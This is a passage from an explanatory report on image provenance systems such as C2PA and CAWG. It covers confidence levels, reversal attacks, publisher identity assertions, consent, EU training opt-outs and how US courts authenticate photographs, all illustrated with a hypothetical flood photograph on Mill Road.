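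High confidence is therefore possible in 20 combinations, which come from two scenarios that both depend on an exact hash match. The table counts possible combinations, not files, so a third of the pictures online would not necessarily get a high-confidence result. Most would currently be in the last group.

"High confidence" here means that the file is the one somebody signed and that nobody has altered the signer's assertions. The assertions may still be false. In Young and colleagues' procedure, a validator that finds a valid attached record does not go on to check for a watermark. An Integrity Clash image with a trusted certificate would therefore pass with high confidence despite its AI watermark. A reader who took that result to mean "no AI" would be wrong, although the procedure worked as designed.

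### Reversal attacks

In a *reversal attack*, somebody uses the marks to make real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real. Young and colleagues' main example needs no forgery. An official who wants people to disbelieve a genuine photograph of the flood on Mill Road could open it in an AI tool, erase a floating leaf and save the result. The tool signs a record which accurately states that AI modified part of the picture, and it adds its watermark. When the official posts this copy, anyone who checks it finds genuine AI marks.

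If someone uses AI to remove a leaf from a real photograph of a flood, people's conclusions about the image depend on how much the checking tool displays. A tool that reads the full provenance record can show a thumbnail of the original and the region that changed, so readers can see that only the leaf is missing. A tool that only detects the watermark may report that the image is AI-generated or modified, and many people will take that to mean there was no flood. Platforms make this mistake more likely when they strip records but leave watermarks in place, because the watermark doesn't show how much of the image was edited.

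Young and colleagues also describe a version of the attack that does not alter the real picture. The attacker uses the picture to generate a close imitation, runs a detector on the imitation and presents the positive result as evidence that the original is AI-generated. They consider a digital signature on the original the only reliable protection against such claims, but people whose devices cannot sign pictures don't have this protection.

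A photographer whose genuine picture receives an AI label may have trouble getting it removed. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal an AI label on human-made work. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that YouTube now lets creators remove labels applied by its internal detection system, but not labels based on more reliable signals, which are the kind a reversal attack produces.

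In the opposite attack, someone strips the marks from an AI image and uses a stolen certificate to sign it as a camera capture. A validator can catch this only after someone reports the theft.

### Who should see weak results

Young and colleagues advise the makers of validation tools to consider showing the public only high-confidence results, and to clearly distinguish any weaker ones they show. Under the same rule, the tools would not display ordinary, unsigned metadata. Otherwise, someone could change the date in an old flood photograph and a validator would display the false date as though it were verified.

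The rule would hide 40 of the 60 combinations, including all ten in which a watermark leads to a stored record that doesn't match the file, as happens when a platform recompresses an AI image. The watermark and record may be the best evidence left for a picture that has spent a week on social media, but an investigator using the public tool would not see them. If the tool showed nothing, the investigator might conclude that the picture had never had a mark.

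To ease this problem, Young and colleagues recommend that companies consider giving forensic investigators access to the weaker signals. They reason that journalists and civil society groups can use a doubtful match safely, because it is only one part of a wider analysis. But each company would then decide who counts as an investigator. A fact-checker at a large agency would probably qualify, while a local reporter or a defence lawyer might not, or might get access only after the story or the trial was over.

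## Authorization: whether the named organisation or person approved the content

If the record attached to the picture of Mill Road names the city's emergency office, people may treat the picture as an official warning and leave their homes. The office authorized the picture only if its staff approved it, but the name could also be there because somebody used the office's software or login.

### What a name on a record can mean

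A name on a record can refer to four different parties, and each leaves something open.

| The name identifies | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The tool that made the file | OpenAI's service signs a generated picture of the flood | Who asked for the picture, and why |
| The account that used the tool | An editing program records the name on a user's account | Whether the user's employer agreed |
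| The publisher that released the file | A local newspaper signs a photograph on its website | Whether the newspaper agrees with the message in it |
| The body that stands behind the message | The emergency office signs a flood warning | Whether the warning is accurate |

Most signatures on AI content identify the tool. C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* describes the typical signer as an application, service or hardware product. When OpenAI's service signs a picture of Mill Road under water, the signature certifies that the service made it. A user wrote the prompt and software signed the result, so OpenAI did not approve what the picture depicts.

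Readers can easily mistake an account name for approval. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Frequently-asked questions*, the "Produced by" line on its Verify site names whoever exported the file, who is often not the rights owner. For a picture from the beta version of Photoshop's credentials feature, the name comes from the user's Adobe account. If a freelancer exports the emergency office's leaflet, the line shows the freelancer's name. It could also show the office's name on a joke picture that an intern exported while logged in to the office's account.

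A publisher can also release something without supporting its message. A newspaper that prints a photograph of an extremist leaflet approves the photograph for publication but does not endorse the leaflet. Its signature on the photograph looks the same as the one it would put on its own editorial cartoon.

### Why C2PA left people and organisations out

Early versions of the C2PA standard let creators add the credentials of individuals who had helped make a record's assertions. Version 2.0, in January 2024, removed all references to humans and organisations as actors, so only hardware and software could be actors.

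The change was meant to protect creators' privacy, but it also had a practical reason. According to the recommendation, the core assertions cover the kinds of facts a signing product would normally assert. A camera can record that it captured an image, but it cannot detect whether an editor approved the image for release. IPTC adds that C2PA has become stricter about who can sign. Newsrooms used to sign manifests directly with their own certificates; now the signing tool must pass the conformance programme.

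C2PA accepts that software often acts for a person or an organisation, and that the identity behind the content can be very important in news. It therefore recommends specifications from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), part of the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), an industry body for digital identity standards.

### How an identity assertion works

CAWG's main addition is the *identity assertion*, a signed statement by a named person or organisation that sits inside the C2PA manifest. CAWG's *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains how a tool adds one. The tool first creates the ordinary assertions, including the hard binding. It lists the ones the publisher wants to vouch for, and the publisher, or a system acting for it, signs the list. The tool then puts this signed list into the manifest and signs the whole claim. With H as the hash function and A₁, A₂ and so on as the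 assertions that the publisher chooses, the result has four parts:

- P = the list, which contains H(hard binding), H(A₁), H(A₂) and so on, and optionally the publisher's role
- I = the publisher's signature on P
- C = the claim, which contains a hash of the identity assertion (P and I together) and of every other assertion
- S = the tool's signature on C

Because P must include the hard binding, moving the emergency office's signature to a different picture causes a mismatch. The office vouches only for what is in P, so if P leaves out the location assertion, only the tool's signature covers the location.

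Several people or organisations can sign the same manifest. CAWG gives the example of a picture that names a photojournalist, a photo editor and a news organisation. The standard roles include creator, editor, publisher and sponsor. One identity assertion can also cover another, so a newspaper can vouch for its photographer's credential.

The specification advises readers to interpret the signature as "authorization of or active participation in" the making of the content. Someone can participate without approving the result. For example, a retoucher may work on a picture for an hour but have no say in its release. An SSL.com sales page, *Cryptographically prove your content is real, and that it came from you*, claims that a CAWG certificate "proves the named entity created or endorses the content". That overstates what the specification supports, since the signature shows only that somebody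 used the named party's credential to sign P.

The publisher's words can also end up in a new context. CAWG describes an attacker who uses a different tool to build a new manifest around a signed file. The attacker could keep the emergency office's identity assertion and add another assertion with a false date. The office's signature would still verify because P has not changed. CAWG offered optional fields for a signer to specify the claim, tool and other signers it expected. DIF (2026) reports that version 1.3, approved by August, removed the field for other signers "and similar fields", and that nobody was known to have implemented them. Readers therefore need software that shows exactly which assertions the office signed.

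### How CAWG verifies a name

An organisation can sign with a certificate, much as a tool does. An individual without a certificate can use an *identity claims aggregator*, a service that collects checks made by others and signs on the person's behalf. CAWG lists four kinds of check:

- an official identity document
- membership of an organisation, or employment by it
- control of an account, such as a social media account
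- control of a cryptocurrency wallet

The person proves their identity to the aggregator once, for example by approving a request in a digital wallet. After that, whenever they make a file, their editing program sends the aggregator the list P and a token that identifies them, and the aggregator returns a credential for that file. Someone using the person's unlocked laptop could therefore probably obtain a credential in that person's name.

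None of these checks shows that a person is authorised to speak for an organisation. Proof of employment at the emergency office shows only that someone worked there on the date of the check. That person could be a cleaner, or could have left since. Control of a social media account shows even less, because anyone can open an account with a plausible name.

The reader also has to trust the aggregator. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion* warns developers that a valid signature from an aggregator proves only that whoever controls a certain identifier made it, and that anyone can create some kinds of identifier. The Initiative's software library therefore trusts only aggregators that the developer has added to a list. But an untrusted aggregator doesn't lower the rating of the manifest around it. A picture can be rated "Trusted" because of the tool's certificate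 while the name "City Emergency Office" in its manifest is unverified, so a viewer that puts one green tick beside both would mislead people.

### Lists of verified news publishers

Publishers' certificates need their own trust list. IPTC runs one for news organisations, the Verified News Publishers List, which CAWG requires compliant validators to support. IPTC's *Certificate lists for the Verified News Publishers programme* includes the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, the German broadcaster WDR and Agence France-Presse among the publishers involved.

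A publisher fills in a questionnaire about its company and news output, and IPTC decides whether to verify the publisher. The publisher also buys a certificate, normally from one of five approved authorities. Under IPTC's certificate policy, updated in November 2026, the authority must check that the organisation is real and registered, and that the person requesting the certificate acts for the organisation. The certificate must carry the same name that IPTC verified.

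The policy excludes certificates held by a vendor whose product signs for several organisations. Listing one would identify every customer of that vendor as a verified news publisher, including any that IPTC had never examined.

IPTC does not judge the quality or truth of what a listed publisher releases. As with other certificates, the authority checks the requester, not the pictures signed later. The list is good evidence that a certificate belongs to the BBC, for example, but it does not show who at the BBC chose a particular picture. It also does not help with the emergency office, which is not a news publisher.

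Few newsrooms have a ready-made way to use the system. In July 2026 IPTC named seven commercial signing products that had passed C2PA's conformance programme, and it knew of only one with built-in support for publishers' identity assertions.

### Endorsement in the narrow sense

CAWG has also drafted an *Endorsement Assertion* (2024), which covers a narrower kind of approval than most readers would expect. A publisher can use it to give another company, such as a content delivery network, signed permission to publish its files, convert them to another format or repackage them. The permission includes a hash of the company's certificates to identify it, and has start and end dates. If the company makes any other change, such as cropping the picture, the endorsement fails validation.

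This would help a reader who sees that a delivery network has re-signed a newspaper's video and wants to know whether the newspaper agreed. But the permission applies to any file the newspaper signs, so it can't show that the newspaper approved a particular video, let alone its message. The draft dates from May 2024, and DIF still lists the project as active.

### Identity and anonymity

The more precisely a record identifies the person who approved content, the more it exposes that person. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* cites a scenario from C2PA's own study of possible harms, in which governments issue digital certificates to all their citizens. If a law required people to attach a journalistic identity to what they post, a government could use the certificates to suppress speech or persecute journalists. Some tools might also sell identity information or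 ignore the guidance on letting users control it.

The World Privacy Forum also quotes an election specialist who tested signed media on an observation mission. The specialist saw a growing "threat of persecution through metadata" because a record can identify a particular phone and its owner. Even without a name, someone who finds the same persistent identifier on several videos can link them to one person.

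Moving identity into an optional add-on lets a camera sign pictures without naming anyone. A government or a platform could still make the add-on compulsory, and C2PA cannot enforce its guidance. CAWG's protections were also limited when the World Privacy Forum finished its technical research in May 2025. The latest draft of the identity specification mentioned removing an identity assertion to protect someone's privacy only in two examples, one about a human rights defender and one about a designer.

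IPTC recommends a workaround called "clean slate stamping". At publication, the newsroom strips all earlier records from a picture and signs a new one that contains only what it is willing to vouch for. IPTC quotes the consultant Paul Reinitz, who argues that nobody can have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity, but that a source can prove their identity privately to a news organisation, which then signs publicly.

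That protects the source, but readers can no longer examine the camera's record themselves, so they have to rely more on the newsroom's approval.

### When a valid signature is not approval

The control and reading premises apply here as they do to any signed statement: the organisation must control its key, and the reader must not take the approval to cover more than it does. To conclude that the organisation approved the picture, the reader needs two more premises:

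1. *Authority.* Whoever used the key had permission to sign this picture for the organisation.
2. *Decision.* Someone with that permission considered this picture before the key signed it.

**A stolen or shared key.** If a thief signs an AI image of Mill Road with a newspaper's key, the control premise fails. CAWG acknowledges that the signed result would be valid under its specification even though the identity is false. IPTC requires approved authorities to have rules for handling keys securely, and to revoke a certificate when its holder reports a breach of those rules. Control also fails if five newspapers share one key, because the signature can't show which of them used it. CAWG warns that sharing makes misuse more damaging, and advises against putting personal credentials on cameras that can't restrict who uses them.

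**An employee who signs without permission.** Suppose a junior press officer at the emergency office has legitimate access to the signing system and releases the flood picture before the director has seen it. The control premise holds because the office gave the employee access, but the authority premise fails because the director had not approved the release. To outsiders, this release looks the same as an approved one. The office could require separate signatures from the press officer and the director. Anyone who knew this rule could then recognise an unapproved release, but few members of the public would know it.

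IPTC advises publishers to sign every version of an image that their systems generate for different screens, which in practice requires automatic signing. If the system also signs drafts, test pages and pictures that nobody has reviewed, a signature doesn't show that anyone approved the picture, even if the key is safe and the system has permission to use it. Automatic signing can still be good evidence of approval if the system releases only what an editor has accepted. But readers would need to know that the newsroom works this way, and the signature doesn't show it.

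**An official account that posts a manipulated picture.** Suppose the emergency office's director asks for the water in the photograph to look deeper, so that residents take the warning seriously, and then approves the result. The control, authority and decision premises all hold, so the office did authorize the picture. The reading premise fails if residents infer that the water was that deep. The signature would be accurate, and it would also be evidence against the office. If the director posts the picture on social media without a signature, the platform's "official" badge is weaker evidence of authorization, because it shows at best whose account was used.

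### Accountability without proof of approval

Defenders of publisher signatures can reply that proof of approval is too high a standard, because a newspaper that signs its pictures is answerable for them whichever employee did the signing. IPTC takes roughly this position when it describes the publisher's identity assertion as a statement that the publisher "stands by the content" and the process behind it. CAWG calls the link between the named party and the listed assertions "non-repudiable", meaning that the signer can't plausibly deny it later. A newspaper that has signed a false picture of Mill Road can't plausibly claim that someone else attached its name, and has to explain what went wrong.

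This argument works well for publishers that can be traced and have a reputation or other interests at stake, and IPTC's checks select for such publishers. It also gives them a reason to protect their keys and limit what their systems sign. The argument applies to pictures from anonymous sources too, because the newsroom takes responsibility in the source's place.

Accountability is weaker for an individual whose only verified identity is a social media account, because that person can abandon the account. Even an established publisher can avoid blame by claiming that somebody stole its key, and outsiders may have no way to test the claim. Accountability also comes late, so a correction the next day does little for residents who left their homes because of a false warning.

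Signing can make it easier for an organisation to disown what it hasn't signed. One of CAWG's examples is a political campaign that signs all its official material and encourages voters to check for the campaign's credentials. Voters who check can then spot fake campaign videos. But if a guest secretly films the candidate insulting voters at a private dinner, that video will have no campaign credential either. The campaign could truthfully say that it never authorized the video, and some voters would take that to mean the dinner never happened.

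## Consent: whether the people shown, and the owners of the material, agreed

Consent is a particular person's agreement to a particular use. In full, person A agrees that B may make use U of item X until time T. A can usually set limits on U and can often withdraw consent before T. Consent is separate from whether the material is accurate and from whether an organisation approved its release. For example, the candidate filmed at the private dinner never agreed to the recording, but the recording may be accurate.

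Suppose the woman wading through the water on Mill Road lets a flood charity print her photograph in an appeal. An insurance company then copies the file from the charity's website and uses it in an advertisement. The two copies are byte-for-byte identical, so they have the same hash and the same C2PA record, and a validator returns the same result for both. She agreed to the charity's use but not the insurer's, and no check that reads only the file can distinguish the two. At best, the file can carry a statement about her agreement, which readers have to weigh like any other assertion.

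### A valid record on a sexual deepfake

Suppose a man uploads a colleague's holiday photograph to an image generator and gets back a sexual picture of her. If the generator signs its output, the manifest will correctly identify the generator and may list the photograph as an ingredient. A validator with the right trust list will rate the record "Trusted", even though the colleague knows nothing about the upload or the picture. Jia and colleagues point out that an investigator may be able to trace content to a particular model even when its use was unauthorised.

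Suppose a man uses an AI tool to put a woman's face in a picture without her consent. An accurate AI label may help her reputation by showing viewers that the scene never happened, but it doesn't repair the harm, because the picture still uses her face in a way she would have refused. If the man hasn't removed the provenance record, it has some practical value to her because it identifies the company whose tool made the picture, and that company may be able to find his account.

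The friend who took the holiday photograph probably owns the copyright and so could sell a licence for it, but the colleague would be wronged just the same. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission by the organisation behind the best-known open licences, calls copyright an unsuitable framework for deepfakes. Creative Commons prefers personality rights, which protect a person's control over their own image or voice. An AI company that wanted to train a model on the photograph would need another, separate agreement.

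| Whose agreement | To what | What current marks can record |
|---|---|---|
| The person shown or heard | Appearing, or having their face or voice imitated | No standard consent statement; the person could sign the file |
| The owner of source material | Reuse of the material in a new work | The source, as an ingredient, without any licence |
| The author of a work | Use of the work to train AI models | A signed or unsigned preference |

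### The training and data mining assertion

Authors have the most developed of these statements. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Training and Data Mining Assertion* (2024) lets "a human actor" put a preference into a C2PA manifest. It defines four uses:

- *data mining*, which means extracting text or data from the file to find patterns, and includes reading the words in a picture
- *AI inference*, which means giving the file to a finished model to get a result
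- *generative training*, which means training a model that can produce new content
- *AI training*, which means training other models, such as ones that classify pictures or detect objects

Each use can be "allowed", "notAllowed" or "constrained". "Constrained" means that conditions apply, and a free-text field can hold them, for example as the name of a licence or the address of a policy. If the creator gives no further information, software must treat "constrained" as "notAllowed". The specification gives the joking example that a file "may only be mined on days whose names end in 'y'". Every day qualifies, but a crawler that can't interpret English sentences couldn't tell whether to proceed.

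The creator can leave out any of the four uses, and tools can add others. There is no dedicated field for the copyright owner or an expiry date. Developers who want permission are advised to contact "the rights holder, author, or signer", who may be three different people. A named person or organisation can vouch for the preference with an identity assertion that covers it. Without one, a reader knows only that someone's software added the preference to the manifest.

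The assertion doesn't encrypt the picture or stop anyone from copying it or training on it. A company that does train on it leaves no trace in the file.

Hardly anyone uses the CAWG training and data mining assertion so far. The Decentralized Identity Foundation lists version 1.1 as a ratified specification, but IPTC's tracking page, *CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion*, reports it for only one of 502 publishers, IPTC itself, on four images. One obstacle, according to Quinn (2025) in slides for IPTC, is that the content must already have a C2PA signature. The assertion may also record that training is allowed, so its presence isn't necessarily an opt-out.

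### The European choice of opt-outs

European Union law could make these preferences matter far more than their uptake suggests. Article 4 of the Copyright Directive allows AI developers to mine publicly available works for training unless the rights holder has objected in a machine-readable form. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect such objections. Providers that sign a voluntary code of practice also promise to follow robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator asks crawlers to stay away from some or all of its pages. The code also covers other protocols that standards bodies have adopted or that have gained general agreement in EU-level discussions.

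To decide which protocols are "generally agreed", the Commission took candidates from a study by the EU's intellectual property office, according to Open Future (2026), and consulted on them from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026. CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act* reports that the Commission will review the resulting list at least every two years.

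C2PA (2026) pointed out that the consultation survey referred to "C2PA TDM Assertions", which its standard does not contain. C2PA considers data-mining preferences and copy protection out of scope, though third parties may add them. The mix-up is understandable because version 1.4 of the standard had such an assertion, which CAWG later took over and relabelled.

CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, reports in *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?* that the consultation covered seven protocols and found strong disagreement. Bitkom, a German industry body, concludes in *Technical TDM Opt Out Solutions* that none of the seven is widely adopted or mature enough to become a standard. The Commission held a workshop on 2 June 2026 and then delayed the second. By September, two protocols were getting most of its attention, according to *Copyright & AI* by the Disruptive Competition Project, which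 argues the technology industry's case. These were CAWG's assertion and TDMRep, which lets a website reserve its rights and link to its licensing terms. On 19 October, Creative Commons was still telling the Commission that opt-outs had "no agreed standard".

The Disruptive Competition Project rejects both and wants the Commission to rely on robots.txt while standards bodies improve it. It objects that a camera's or editing program's signature doesn't show who owns the copyright, which may belong to a photo agency, that a fixed statement in a file goes out of date when somebody sells the rights, and that web platforms routinely strip metadata. The last objection is the strongest, and platform audits support it. The first applies equally to robots.txt, because whoever runs a website can write that file, including someone who has reposted other people's photographs.

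A picture agency may license one photograph to dozens of websites without controlling the robots.txt file on any of them. CEPIC therefore wants the Commission to recognise IPTC metadata, which has carried rights information inside pictures for more than 20 years, alongside signals that apply to a whole site. Recognising both makes sense because they fail in different situations.

At the end of October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a new robots.txt instruction that lets a site ask all crawlers at once not to use its content for training. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, explains that the proposal has no official status at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, but could become the usual method anyway because all four companies have committed to it by 2027. The instruction covers only training,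 while CAWG's assertion has a separate entry for inference, where Cooper thinks the industry's attention has shifted. Compliance is voluntary in either case, as Abu-Fadel (2026) stresses in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*.

The people in the pictures have no say in these choices. Draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board give them some indirect protection by advising AI developers to avoid websites that block scraping and websites for minors (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*). But a site's operator decides whether to block crawlers, so the woman on Mill Road can't make that choice for the newspaper's website.

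### Permission for a face or a voice

CAWG has no equivalent assertion for likeness. The nearest thing is for the person shown to sign the file. The musician FKA Twigs illustrates how that might work. She made an AI clone of herself to interact with fans, and according to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, people accepted the clone once they knew she endorsed it. The foundation argues that provenance records could let fans check which AI interactions she had approved. An aggregator would confirm that she controls, say, her official social media account, and the clone's output would then be signed with her credential.

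If the clone produced thousands of replies, the signature would be weak evidence that Twigs agreed to any one of them, because she would have approved the system without seeing the replies. A newsroom's automatic signing has the same limit.

Universal Music Group and the Recording Industry Association of America are exploring the use of ISNI, a standard number that identifies an artist, in files that use the artist's image and likeness. A label or manager attaches the number, and a reader has to take their word that the artist agreed, because the number shows only who the artist is.

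Some voice-cloning services ask a customer to read a new sentence aloud, then compare the recording with the voice samples the customer uploaded. This checks whether the speaker matches the samples, although an impostor might pass with a clone made elsewhere. The company keeps the result, so a later listener can't inspect it. The check also doesn't establish what the customer may do with the voice afterwards, for example if the customer hands the account to an employer.

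### Withdrawal, children and altered photographs

Suppose the woman on Mill Road signs a consent statement in March and withdraws her consent in May. The charity takes the photograph down, but other people's copies still contain her signed statement, and it still verifies. With a trusted timestamp, it could go on verifying for decades. The statement accurately records that she agreed in March, but a publisher needs to know whether she agrees now.

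An expiry date would limit the damage, but an online register would work better because she could change her entry and software could look it up. The Commission has paid for a feasibility study of such a register for training opt-outs. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that the register would depend on technology that recognises a work after people have shared, reformatted or renamed it, and that it would not rule on who owns the work. The register's operator would also see which pictures people are checking, much as the operator of an online check for revoked certificates sees which certificates people are checking. Changing an entry would not affect a model that has already finished training on the picture.

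A father signs a statement that his seven-year-old daughter may appear in a school brochure. An aggregator can check his passport to confirm who he is, but the passport doesn't show that he is her father or that he has custody, and her mother may have refused. The statement should also lapse when the daughter is old enough to decide for herself, but an expiry date on her eighteenth birthday would reveal her date of birth to everyone who reads the record.

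If someone uses an AI tool to put a looted television in the woman's arms in the flood photograph, the tool keeps the earlier manifest as an ingredient. Her signature in that manifest correctly matches only the original picture. But viewing software that searched the file's history for a consent statement and displayed "consent: yes" would mislead people, because she agreed only to the original.

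The same strictness causes trouble for honest users. If the charity shrinks the photograph for mobile phones, her signature no longer matches the smaller copy. She could list the changes she accepts, such as resizing and cropping. But a crop that removes the rescue worker holding her arm might change what the picture seems to show, and she may not have thought of that when she agreed.

### More than one party's word

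If the charity signs an assertion that the woman agreed, a reader has only the charity's word for it. Better evidence would require her to sign with her own key, and someone independent to confirm that the key's holder is the person in the picture. CAWG's checks can establish a name or control of an account, but none compares a face with a photograph.

The statement would also need to fill in the five blanks in a form that software can read, bind the answers to the picture, and show where a reader can check whether she has withdrawn consent. Part of this work has begun. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, JPEG Trust, a project under the international standards body ISO, is standardising how permissions and commercial terms travel with content.

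None of this would show whether she understood the terms and was free to refuse. An abusive partner with her unlocked phone could sign for her, or stand beside her while she signed. A witness, such as a careful notary, could add evidence by speaking to her alone. An actor licensing a digital double to a film studio can afford that, but nobody will do it for holiday photographs like the ones the man in the deepfake example used.

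### The people whom a record exposes

A provenance record can use someone's data without their agreement. According to the World Privacy Forum, C2PA's specifications call for systems that let creators and publishers opt in. The Decentralized Identity Foundation responds to such concerns by saying that C2PA alone records only tools and times, and that CAWG lets creators choose what to disclose about themselves. But a C2PA manifest can also contain a precise location.

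Giving creators a choice also does nothing for the woman in the water. If the photographer opts in, the record can place her on Mill Road at a certain minute, and nobody has to ask her. If the newspaper blurs her face before publication, the new manifest may still contain the camera's original one, with a thumbnail of the unblurred picture. C2PA allows the newspaper to delete that thumbnail, but someone there has to know it exists. Even then, deleted information "may still be accessible" in some cases, according to C2PA's own study of possible harms, as quoted by the World Privacy Forum. For example, an online database might hold a copy of the full record, and a watermark in the blurred picture could lead to it.

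## Truthfulness: whether what the content shows or says is true

Suppose the picture of Mill Road passes every test so far. Nobody has altered the file, the signing camera's certificate leads to the trust list, an editor approved the picture, and the woman in the water agreed to appear. The road may still have been dry that morning. C2PA warns in its explainer that a file's recorded history can't by itself show whether the content is "true, accurate or factual". It also says that provenance can help establish the truth about a file's origin and history, but people who ask whether a flood picture is true usually want to know whether the road flooded.

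### Genuine, reliable and true

Archivists have long had to distinguish whether a document is genuine from whether it is truthful. The archival scholar Luciana Duranti drew on diplomatics, a discipline that European scholars developed in the seventeenth century to expose forged charters. She calls a record *authentic* if it is what it is presented as, which depends on how people have passed it on and kept it. She calls it *reliable* if it can stand for the facts it describes, which depends on who made it, by what procedure and how completely.

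The city's emergency office might have an engineer log the water level on Mill Road every hour. The log is genuine if it is the office's and nobody has altered it. It is reliable if the engineer stood at the gauge and followed the procedure. An entry is true if the water was at the recorded height. Even a careful engineer can misread a gauge, so a genuine and reliable log can contain a false entry. A stranger who guesses that the road is under water may be right, but nobody should rely on the guess.

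Duranti's 1989 work on diplomatics gives the example of a certificate that a public authority issues in the proper form but fills with untrue information. Such a certificate is legally and diplomatically authentic but historically false. A photograph that someone has signed with a false caption is in the same position.

C2PA's checks mainly test whether a record is genuine. They also provide some evidence that the record is reliable. For instance, a company whose generator signs a statement that it made an image is well placed to know whether it did. But no check compares what the image shows with the real world.

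The word "authenticity" causes confusion here because people in different fields define it differently.

| Source | What "authenticity" means |
|---|---|
| Duranti | The record is what it claims to be |
| US Federal Rules of Evidence | The exhibit is what the party offering it claims it is |
| C2PA | Software can verify that nobody has tampered with a set of facts about the content |
| Golaszewski and colleagues | Among other things, the content truthfully represents real events |

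Golaszewski and colleagues write that C2PA provides "not proof of authenticity", while C2PA's explainer describes an icon that marks verified content as "authentic and intact". Each statement is correct under its own definition of authenticity.

### How US courts treat a photograph

Suppose a resident sues the city in a US federal court over a blocked drain and offers a photograph to prove that Mill Road flooded on 3 March. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, she must offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the photograph is what she claims it is. She can usually do this by testifying that she was there and that the picture shows what she saw. The judge decides whether she has met this standard and does not have to believe that the photograph is genuine. The jury then decides whether it is genuine and what it proves.

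Since December 2017, two further rules have let a party replace that witness with a qualified person's written certification. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system, if the certification shows that the system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, if somebody has verified the copy, usually by comparing hashes. C2PA's hard binding does a similar job. But a validator's result is not a certification, so a qualified person would still have to describe the process in writing, and the other side would need notice and a fair chance to challenge it.

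The committee that drafted the two rules explained in its notes that even if an expert certifies that a spreadsheet came from a particular computer, the other side can still object that its figures are unreliable. Likewise, a certification could show that the resident's photograph came off her phone unchanged, but the city could still argue that the phone's clock was wrong or that the water came from a burst pipe.

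If a neighbour typed the caption "Mill Road this morning" into the file, those words are a statement made outside court, and the hearsay rule generally stops the resident from using them to prove that the photograph was taken that morning. A signature over the caption would help show who typed it but would not remove the hearsay objection.

Rule 901(b)(9) mixes genuineness with reliability because it lets a party authenticate a system's output by showing that the system produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a *Texas Law Review* essay, examines the evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried's call to abolish that provision.

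All these rules assume that judges and jurors can tell genuine media from synthetic media well enough, or can at least recognise when they can't. The legal scholars Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier call this an unstated premise, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). The premise looks weak, because Jia and colleagues cite research in which people did little better than chance at telling AI-generated faces from real ones, and sometimes found the synthetic faces more trustworthy.

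A prosecution can also advance well before anyone tests its evidence. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal indictment in Texas that rested on fabricated audiovisual material from a confidential informant. The government later had the case dismissed, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Brinsa stresses that nobody has established that AI was involved, and finds no sign in the public record that a forensic examination caught the fabrication.

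Federal rule-makers have been considering AI evidence since October 2023 but have not changed a rule. Their main proposal, Rule 707, would apply the reliability standard for expert witnesses to machine output that amounts to an expert opinion and is presented without an expert. It drew testimony at two hearings and more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). In June 2026 the committee's parent body sent the proposal back for further study alongside the question of deepfakes, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

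A separate working draft, Rule 901(c), deals with deepfakes. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an exhibit would first have to offer enough evidence for a jury to find that it did. The party offering the exhibit would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher bar than the present one. The need for such a rule is uncertain. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Meta had warned about deepfake evidence, but that few cases had come to light.

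A signed record would be most useful under a rule like 901(c), because it bears directly on whether a camera or a generator made the file. C2PA claims in its explainer that a verified credential makes a court more likely to admit footage of police violence. That is plausible, but once the footage is admitted, the jury would still have to decide what happened before the recording began. The benefit is smaller in current practice. According to Epstein, C2PA does not set out how to authenticate media, and it is currently useful as digital evidence only for files whose creators chose to disclose AI use and whose credentials survived.

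### From a valid record to a true claim

Outside a courtroom, nobody makes a reader consider these questions one at a time. Someone in a hurry might reason like this:

1. The picture has a valid record.
2. So a camera took it.
3. So the scene was real.
4. So the claim made with it is true.

Each step introduced by "so" can fail even when everything before it is correct. The table lists four pictures with valid records for which the argument fails.

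| Picture and caption | Taken by a camera | Scene unstaged | Caption true |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI illustration, "Artist's impression of Mill Road this morning" | No | Does not apply | Yes |
| Water from a fire hydrant, "River floods Mill Road" | Yes | No | No |
| Old flood in another town, "Mill Road this morning" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Close crop of one puddle, "Mill Road under water" | Yes | Yes | No |

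Suppose a newspaper's photographer can't reach a flood, so the editor has an AI tool draw it from a reporter's description, and the picture is accurate. The tool signs the picture and records that a generative model made it. This record is as valid as one from a camera, so the reader has to open it and check the source type to see whether a camera was involved. Even a record that names a camera can be wrong, as the Nikon incident showed.

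The illustration also shows that a report isn't false just because its picture was made with AI. If the reporter stood on Mill Road and described the water accurately, the caption is true, and someone who dismisses the picture as "just AI" will dismiss a correct report. But the evidence for the flood is the reporter's word, not the picture, because the tool would have drawn the same water if the reporter had made up the description.

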